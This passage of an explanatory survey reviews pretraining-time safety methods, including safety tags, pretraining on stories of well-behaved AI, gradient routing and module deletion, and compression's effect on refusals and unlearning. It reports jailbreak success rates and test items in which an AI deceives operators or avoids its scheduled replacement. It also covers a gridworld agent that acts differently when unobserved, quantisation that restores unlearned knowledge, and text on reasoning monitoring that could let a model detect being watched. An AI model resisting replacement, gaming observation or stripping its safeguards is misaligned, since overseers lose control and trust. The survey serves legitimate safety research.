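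The warning tag and SafeBeam together account for almost half of the net fall (14.7 of 30.5 points). Rewriting contributed 10.2 points, while refusals and moral education together contributed 10.6. Filtering, the remaining component, made the model less safe when used alone. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but their numbers don't support this. Their text gives 20.0% for that step but their chart gives 23.0%, and even the lower figure would make the gain only 5.1 points. They tested the treatments in only one order, and each might contribute more or less in a different position.

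For an open-weight model, the relevant figure is 23.0%, since users can switch SafeBeam off. This is still much better than 38.8%. However, mathematics problems are a mild test, and they don't show whether refusals learned in pretraining also survive ablation.

The paper also argues that the tag has to be present during pretraining, because attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the researchers introduced the tag only in finetuning, compared with about 8% for the full method. But the model with the late tag had ordinary pretraining, so it seems to have also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the tag's timing.

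In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing. They started the treatments at the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout. It was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result. With ordinary generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models at that stage. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means, but later starts worked better against automatically optimised jailbreaks. A later start also means less treated text, so these experiments can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

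### Adding text about well-behaved AI systems

Grosse and colleagues' influence scores linked an assistant's wish to avoid shutdown to stories such as one about a computer called Hal. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the connection by changing how much text about AI their models read. They started from questions about how an AI system should behave and generated documents in which the system makes a good or a bad choice. Before treatment, an invented example might be:

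> An AI system at a port finds that it can change the date on which its operators plan to replace it. What does it do?

The matching training document describes the good choice and the reason for it:

> The scheduling system could have changed the date, but it left the file unchanged because the decision belonged to its operators. It also told them that its access was too broad.

The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. The unfiltered model built on the one O'Brien's team had used as a baseline for its filtered models. For the second model, a keyword filter removed almost all text about AI from the training data. For the other two, the researchers added generated documents about badly behaved or well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered text. These documents made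 up about 1% of the two models' training tokens.

Tice's team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety articles and textbooks. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the operators or avoiding shutdown. The model is told that it is an AI assistant, and its score is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned action. The team averaged the score over eight versions of the prompt, with the answers in both orders. They generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 questions and held back the other 1,503.

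| Model after pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that web text makes models prone to misbehave. A model this small may often be choosing almost at random. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, and it carries over to the held-back questions. But those questions have the same format and come from the same field, so the model may simply have learned that AI assistants pick the responsible-sounding option. The test doesn't measure what the model would do over a long task with real tools.

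The researchers then gave all four models the same finetuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the unfiltered model chose it 34% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 points before finetuning to 25 afterwards, so roughly two thirds of it remained, although the added system prompt makes this comparison inexact. The finetuning was also an easy test of whether the gap would last, because its safety examples were mostly about users' harmful requests, not about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. A developer who finetuned on examples of AI deception and power-seeking might close more of the gap.

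Adding the documents late worked nearly as well. In a comparison of finetuned models, misalignment was 13.2% when the researchers included the documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they added them in a short extra stage of one billion tokens at the end. Late addition is more practical because each full pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 hours, while a developer can repeat a short final stage until the documents work.

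Adding the documents throughout training lowered the average score over seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%. Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minor, but scores on two tests of everyday science and physical reasoning each fell by 11 points, which seems too large to call minor. Adding the documents only late in training lowered the average by two points. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The added documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

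### When toxic text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that training a model on posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, makes it behave worse at first but makes its behaviour easier to correct afterwards. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added 4chan posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it runs.

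The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is an automatic 0 to 100 rating of the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
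|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Finetuning on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Strong steering damages the 4chan model more than the clean one, so comparing the two at the same strength is slightly unfair. But the 4chan model with weak steering is less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss is much lower. The benefit also appears with finetuning on pairs of answers, but almost disappears with finetuning on example answers. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and rose at higher proportions. The best proportion would probably differ for a larger model.

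Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and a network has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with anger, then moving the activations 5 units away from toxicity also moves them 4 units away from anger, and the model gets worse at writing about angry people. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature overlapped less with the others as it became more common in the training data.

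Adding 4chan text may therefore give toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer can change with less damage to the model's other behavior. The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this but less direct. Linear probes detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately on average in the 4chan model, though more of its components allowed very accurate detection. It is less certain that the 4chan model resists jailbreaks better. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

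### Why this doesn't carry over to hazardous knowledge

These results don't justify training a model on instructions for making pathogens. Learning to recognise insults gives a model little new ability. The 4chan model is somewhat more toxic without steering, but the clean model is toxic too. Text about pathogens, however, contains facts that the model might otherwise never learn. A distinct internal direction could make those facts easier to suppress, but anyone with the weights could reverse the suppression and recover them.

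This fits the distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and tendencies. To test it, they attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining* with a prompt full of examples. The model trained on filtered text was considerably easier to jailbreak than the one trained on ordinary text. This supports their claim about tendencies, though only in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Li's team did not test hazardous knowledge.

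### Teaching false biology

O'Brien's team also tried adding text to block knowledge. They reasoned that if ignorance of biological threats protects a model, false beliefs about them might protect it further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. The first version changed technical details so that a non-expert would not notice, and the second filled the text with school-level cell biology. A harmless invented sentence shows the difference:

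> *Original:* The measles virus stores its genes in a single strand of RNA.
>
> *Subtle version:* The measles virus stores its genes in a closed ring of DNA.
>
> *Obvious version:* The measles virus stores its genes in its chloroplasts and divides by mitosis.

The false documents slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but they did not help against the other attacks and sometimes did harm. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, even though the information in them was false. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also suspect that the models did not learn a coherent set of falsehoods because each paper was rewritten separately. For example, measles might have a ring of DNA in one paper and a double strand in another.

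This may be partly why Tice's documents worked and these did not. Tice's team wrote thousands of documents for each question, all leading to the same choice, to teach the model a general tendency. Blocking knowledge this way would require a consistent false answer for every dangerous fact, including those the developer has not thought of. O'Brien's team notes that an earlier, smaller demonstration by Anthropic succeeded, so better-designed documents might still work.

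### When to add and when to remove

Removing text makes the most sense when the target is specific knowledge that appears in few documents, especially if the developer plans to release the weights. Rewriting is a poor substitute here because it is meant to preserve information. For example, a document rewritten as a lecture on why an experiment is dangerous may still explain how to do it.

Adding text has worked better than removing it for changing a model's tendencies. In Tice's unfinetuned models, removing text about AI lowered misalignment from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Adding text also doesn't require the developer to find every bad example in the corpus. Keeping some toxic text is reasonable if the developer will correct the model afterwards and controls how it runs, but it is riskier in an open-weight model,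 where users can remove the correction.

Some text affects both what a model knows and how it tends to behave. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching it. They suggest that developers may need to filter out such text even while adding stories about AI systems that behave well.

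## Training a capability into weights that can be deleted

A filter has to find dangerous text before training begins, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing leaves the dangerous text in the corpus but lets it update only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Routing* (2024), partly for cases where the labels on the text are incomplete. The method can also produce two models from one training run, one with the sensitive knowledge and one without.

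### One training step

Shilov and colleagues used a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to remove biology from their Wikipedia model. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They then split the training text into three groups.

| Kind of text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
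|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Reserved weights only |
| Retain | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For a forget example, such as an article about enzymes, the model predicts each token with all its weights. The training program computes a gradient for every weight, then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero before the update.

For a retain example, such as an article about a medieval battle, the program switches off the reserved weights before the model makes its prediction. This trains the general weights to work without the reserved weights, which will later be deleted.

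The model trains on unlabelled text in the ordinary way. Most of the corpus was unlabelled, because the researchers put only 10% of the non-biology articles in the retain group. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

A toy model with two weights shows the effect. Its prediction is *g* + *r*, where *g* is a general weight and *r* a reserved one. The right answer on dangerous text is 1, and the loss is ½(*g* + *r* − 1)², so both weights have the gradient *g* + *r* − 1. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on a forget example has these results:

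- ordinary training moves both weights to 0.1
- SGTM moves *r* to 0.1 and leaves *g* at 0

Deleting *r* from the SGTM model brings the prediction back to 0, as if the model had never seen the example.

### The original method

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations instead of at the weights. Weights in lower layers get their gradients through the activations above them, so blocking gradients at some activations also changes what the lower layers learn. SGTM avoids this by computing every gradient normally and then discarding some. Cloud and colleagues' method also covered only some layers, and even in those layers, the weights that carry the layer's output onwards could still learn from forget text.

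Shilov and colleagues, who include Cloud, found that these differences mattered a great deal. By the end of training, a model trained with the original method performed about as well on Wikipedia as a model trained on filtered text had after a fifth of its training. However, Shilov and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and Cloud and colleagues report that their method is sensitive to its settings.

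The original paper's largest language test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology papers by 1.69, but raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two of the hazardous papers. Afterward, the loss on web text was only 0.03 above its original level, while the loss on the hazardous papers was still 0.18 above.

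This is evidence of some removal, though an attack that uses only two papers is weak. The effect also extended well beyond the 20 labelled tokens, since the loss on the rest of the hazardous text was still 0.17 higher.

### Why missed text does less harm

Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". They suggest that labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved weights, and that these features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the general weights to learn from.

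In the toy model, suppose labelled examples have already raised *r* to 0.9 when an unlabelled dangerous example arrives. The remaining error is 0.1, so the example moves *g* by only 0.01. Without *r*, the error would be 1 and *g* would move by 0.1. The toy model leaves out a harder case, in which the unlabelled text contains facts that no labelled text covers, so the error is large and both weights change.

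Absorption seems to require that the reserved weights help predict unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own module. When some of the forget text had no label, DEMix's general module learned it, and deleting the module for forget text removed nothing.

To measure how much gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They hid the labels on some of the Spanish text and asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to do equally well. With 144 million hidden tokens, the answer was 965,000:

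leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. If leakage kept falling with model size, that would be an advantage over filtering, since a fixed number of missed documents can affect a model of any size.

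Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption inside the model. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did, as the theory predicts. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. These results only partly confirm the mechanism, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

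A more practical concern is that the researchers hid the Spanish labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes and may miss a whole type of document, such as forum posts written in slang. The reserved weights would then be trained on fewer examples similar to the missed documents. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English.

Absorption may work for behaviour too. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to reach a diamond rather than a ghost on a grid. Only some episodes were observed, meaning that the training program had a label for which one the network reached, and the network could detect whether it was being observed. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts when observed and to head for nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing, observed episodes updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, and unobserved ones updated everything.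 With 5% of episodes observed, the diamond module alone worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many. The task is very simple, and a language model's tendencies may not separate this neatly.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues' main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. Wikipedia is a better test of labelling errors because its articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much effective training compute each model lost compared with an ordinary one.

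| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge, because they trained on other articles with the compute that filtering saved. SGTM had a penalty of 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures), equivalent to slightly slower training.

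Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, since it removes more biology knowledge at any given level of other knowledge. But this compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in their training. Among the finished models, SGTM removes more biology than the weak filter but does considerably more damage to medicine and chemistry, so the better choice depends on how dangerous the remaining biology knowledge is.

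The relearning test is more clearly in SGTM's favour, at least against finetuning-based unlearning. The researchers finetuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The number of biology tokens needed was:

- 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations
- 85 million after weak filtering
- 92 million after strict filtering
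- 92 million after SGTM

The corpus contained only about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed two thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as the corpus had originally provided. That is close to learning it from scratch. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering disappeared when the researchers compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability. The SGTM model also regained biology faster than the filtered model at first, so some of the knowledge was probably not removed thoroughly.

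Getting two models from one run did not work well with these settings. Even before the deletion, the model had lost 85% of its effective compute on biology, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. Reserving more neurons and letting biology text update some shared weights reduced this loss to 30%, but the loss after deletion was then 88%, less than with either filter.

### One module for each subject

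Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are designed to keep the full model useful. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules to each MLP layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A company could then turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

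When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. When the model trains on general text, the program sometimes turns on a random module so that general ability won't depend on which modules are on.

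Raising the probability makes the model more useful but removal less effective. The researchers measure both with a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it predicts the topic as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. On a set of children's stories, raising the probability from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

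These stories covered 48 topics, and the researchers used a 26-million-parameter model with modules for four of those topics. In one test story, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring noise before dawn. He finds a small glowing alien in his yard when the module for alien encounters is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) starts with a model trained only on general stories, freezes it and trains a small set of add-on weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that finetunes a finished model to make its predictions on the forget text as uncertain as possible.

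| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In this test, GRAM did about as well as filtering. Its ratio on removed topics was 0.77, and the filtered models scored 0.78 without ever seeing those topics. The ratios are this high because simple stories have so much in common that a model can predict a new topic fairly well. Relearning, however, undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect. LoRA's lower score on removed topics probably comes partly from its weaker general ability.

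### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA nearly matched filtering, both on the subjects they kept and on the ones they removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one.

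GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues attacked it with only about half a million tokens from each subject, repeated up to 200 times. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect more text to restore some of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens, and O'Brien's team used about 300 million against its filtered models.

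Four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and reproducing them all with filtering would take 16 training runs. The main experiments tested six combinations: no modules, each module alone and all four together. With all four on, the GRAM model predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. LoRA got worse on every subject when the researchers turned on all its add-on weights at once. They do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better than LoRA's add-on weights.

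The other difference appeared when the researchers removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM handled unlabelled text much as SGTM does, by keeping every module active and training all of them. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, and its general ability was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

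This is good evidence for absorption in a more realistic setting, but the comparison overstates the practical advantage over filtering. The filtered model was trained on all the unlabelled text, including the sensitive half that the researchers had hidden. A real developer with that many labels would use them to train a classifier and filter the rest. The labels were also missing at random, as in the Spanish experiment.

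LoRA may be the better choice for a developer who has good labels and needs only one subject at a time. It did about as well as GRAM at 800 million parameters, and its base model is never trained on the sensitive text, so the developer can be confident about what is left after removing the add-on weights. Roland and colleagues warn that their experiments suit LoRA because there was little sensitive text to learn. A small set of add-on weights might lack the capacity to learn much more.

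### Removing a single article

A developer using SGTM or GRAM has to choose the sensitive subjects before pretraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method, NULLs, that is meant to postpone this choice by making every source removable. NULLs keeps a shared set of MLP neurons active for all text and adds a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source uses its own small set of sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the source's name.

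NULLs leaves all gradients unblocked and relies on the fact that text from other sources keeps changing the shared neurons, while each sink is active for only a small fraction of those sources. A fact that appears in one article should therefore be learned first in that article's sinks. Once the model predicts the fact correctly, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. Facts that many articles mention can still build up in the shared neurons.

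Ghosal's team trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each article used 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer. To test whether the model knew a fact, they compared the probability it gave the right answer with the average probability it gave plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts that only the original article contained but kept facts that other articles shared. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two gradient-based unlearning methods damaged related facts as quickly as the target facts.

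Ghosal and colleagues also removed the Harry Potter books from a model. They report that the removal resisted a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

The Wikipedia test leaves all the weights in place, which is fine for a hosted model but not for one that anyone can download. Someone with the weights and the code could work out an article's sinks from its title and turn them back on. Deleting the sinks permanently would prevent this, but other articles use them too. Each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, so if *n* articles have independent random selections, the share that survives is

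(1 − 0.0125)ⁿ

About half the pool would be gone after 55 deletions. NULLs therefore seems better suited to removing a few sources from an open-weight model than to handling thousands of requests. It is also a poor fit for dangerous knowledge that appears in many articles, unless the developer treats all those articles as one source.

### Larger models and real use

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger ones. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes, because they trained each only once. At 5 billion parameters, the score with the virology module on also departed from the trend. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, which they had not fully adjusted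 for.

Larger models have lower ratios, but Roland and colleagues note in a post about the work that these models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Suppose training a small model takes 1 unit of compute and training a large one takes 100. If their ratios on virology are 0.6 and 0.3, the small model predicts virology as well as an ordinary model trained with 0.6 units, and the large model as well as one trained with 30. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a low ratio is not enough to show that a frontier model is safe.

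Some of that ability comes from text that nobody would label as dangerous. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Deleting a module can't remove what the general weights have learned from textbooks. If a developer trains the module on the textbooks as well, deleting it will leave the model bad at biology in general.

The experiments also measured how well models predict text, mostly on harmless substitutes such as Spanish or Lisp. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. They expect a model treated with SGTM to use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, as models trained on filtered data do.

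Nobody has yet shown that the separation remains after the finetuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. That finetuning could train some of the modules' knowledge into the general weights, for example if the developer leaves the modules on while training the model to answer science questions. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as an open problem. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models.

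## Compressing a trained model: pruning, quantisation, low-rank approximation and distillation

A developer has to plan gradient routing before pretraining begins, but anyone with a finished model can compress it. Companies do this mainly to save memory and computation. Anwar and colleagues asked whether compression might also remove dangerous capabilities that nobody has noticed. Pruning, quantisation and low-rank approximation mostly don't, because they discard what matters least to a model's average performance, which may be its refusals rather than its knowledge of pathogens. Distillation, the fourth main technique, can come close to removing a capability if the developer first suppresses it in the original model.

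### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a method from 2023, also considers how strongly each weight's input is active. A weight *w* that receives an input *x* contributes *w·x* to the layer's output, so removing the weight removes that contribution. Squaring it and adding it up over a sample of text gives *w*² · Σ*x*², and the score is the square root:

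score = |w| · √(Σ x²)

The program removes the weights with the lowest scores, and no further training is necessary.

Suppose, for example, that the sample has 10,000 tokens. One weight, of size 0.1, receives an input of 1 on every token, so its score is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Another, of size 2, receives an input of 1 on a single token about a virus and 0 everywhere else, so its score is 2 × 1 = 2. Wanda would remove the larger weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would start with the smaller one.

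Here Wanda happens to remove some knowledge about a virus, but it would also remove a weight that the model used only for a rare bird or for recognising a harmful request. If the sample contains few harmful requests, the weights that the model uses to refuse them look almost useless. A developer could instead remove weights based on their link to one dangerous subject, but that is ablation rather than general-purpose compression.

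Researchers have studied the safety of compressed models since at least 2024, when Hong and colleagues examined their trustworthiness in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) used Wanda to prune three chat models (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2) and tested them on 225 harmful tasks. Moderate pruning made the models more resistant to jailbreaks without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. It also helped against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request.

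However, the benefit depended on how safe each model was before pruning. Hasan and colleagues found that the pruned models had sharper attention and reacted more strongly to the artificial wording of jailbreak prompts. This suggests that pruning made existing refusals harder to get around, not that the models had forgotten how to do the harmful tasks. The steady benchmark scores also make a large loss of knowledge unlikely.

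Pruning could also bring back a hidden ability, as deleting a few neurons did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found that pruning or quantising the weights made models less safe.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. The basic formula, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give it, is

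Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, Δ is the distance between grid points and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group being rounded. If the largest absolute weight is 0.8, Δ is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use a sample of general text to reduce rounding errors.

Quantisation rounds weights without regard to what they do. Zhang and Wang's team finetuned one model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books, then divided each model's material into a forget set and a retain set. Before any unlearning, 4-bit quantisation lowered the news model's knowledge score by 15% on the forget set and 13% on the retain set. The Harry Potter model's score fell by 38% on the forget set and 25% on the retain set. Both models lost more on the forget set, but they also lost too much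 on the retain set for a developer to use quantisation to remove one subject and keep the other.

Compression can weaken a model's refusals much more than its knowledge. Zhang and Chen's team left the weights at full precision and tested seven ways of approximating the activations in ten models with safety training. Some methods quantise the activations, while others set small activations to zero or replace complicated functions with polynomials. In the most striking case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1 of 520 requests before approximation and 360 after it (0.19% and 69.23%), while its general performance hardly changed.

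Approximations in the first few layers harmed safety the most, and those in later layers had almost no effect on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that harmful requests produce activations similar to one another, and that approximation errors push these activations towards those typical of harmless requests. The model then fails to recognise the request as harmful but can still write a useful answer. They propose additional safety training to make refusals withstand such errors. Developers who hope to remove dangerous capabilities by compressing a model may therefore remove its refusals instead.

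### How quantisation can undo unlearning

Quantisation can also restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. On a grid with a step of 0.1, both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantised model is nearly the same as a quantised copy of the original, which still has the knowledge. On an 8-bit grid with a step of 0.00625, they would round to 0.51875 and 0.5375, and most of the change would survive.

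Zhang and Wang's team tested this with two families of unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget set worse, while negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. To protect other knowledge, the researchers either also trained the model on a retain set or penalised changes in its outputs on that set. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the original text of the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

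| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed outputs | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changed outputs | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

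Quantising to 8 bits barely affected unlearning. At 4 bits, three of the four methods failed badly. The fourth, gradient ascent with training on the retain set, ended up close to the model trained without the books, although its answers to questions about the books recovered. Gradient ascent without protection for other knowledge also withstood quantisation, but only because it had made the model useless.

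Across both datasets, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that methods with such protection left 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The 83% average is probably measured against the quantised original model rather than the full-precision one, which would overstate the recovery somewhat, though it is still very large. For gradient ascent with a penalty, they report that quantisation brought back about 89% of the original knowledge, which matches 75.6 divided by the quantised original's score of 85.3. Compared with the full-precision original, the share is 76%.

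Another result supports the rounding explanation. Gradient ascent with a penalty had also damaged the model's knowledge of the retain set, lowering its score from 66.9 to 33.7. After 4-bit quantisation, the score rose to 51.3, almost the same as the original model's score after quantisation, 50.5. Quantisation seems to have undone both the unlearning and its side effects.

The paper's claim that a weight must move by more than half a step before its rounded value changes is slightly too simple. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 has its rounded value change from 0.5 to 0.6. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.02 alters the rounded value about one time in five. *QUAIL* (2026) more carefully argues that small changes disappear with high probability.

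GPTQ and AWQ gave results similar to those of simple rounding. People often quantise open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, and could restore the unlearned knowledge by accident. Developers can also use a 4-bit copy to test unlearning quickly, without further training.

One remedy is to make larger changes to the model during unlearning. Unlearning benchmarks typically use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining Llama 3 8B. The researchers tried rates up to 0.0002 and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO and training on the retain set, this cut the match with the books after 4-bit quantisation from 66.0 to zero. The side effects varied widely. Combined with gradient ascent, the method lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that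 the results are very sensitive to the settings.

### Low-rank approximation

Low-rank approximation replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix W as a sum of components, ordered by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component detects one pattern **v** in the layer's input and writes one pattern **u** to its output, with strength σ. Keeping only the components with the largest σ saves memory. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but 512 components can be stored in about 4.2 million (2 × 4,096 × 512).

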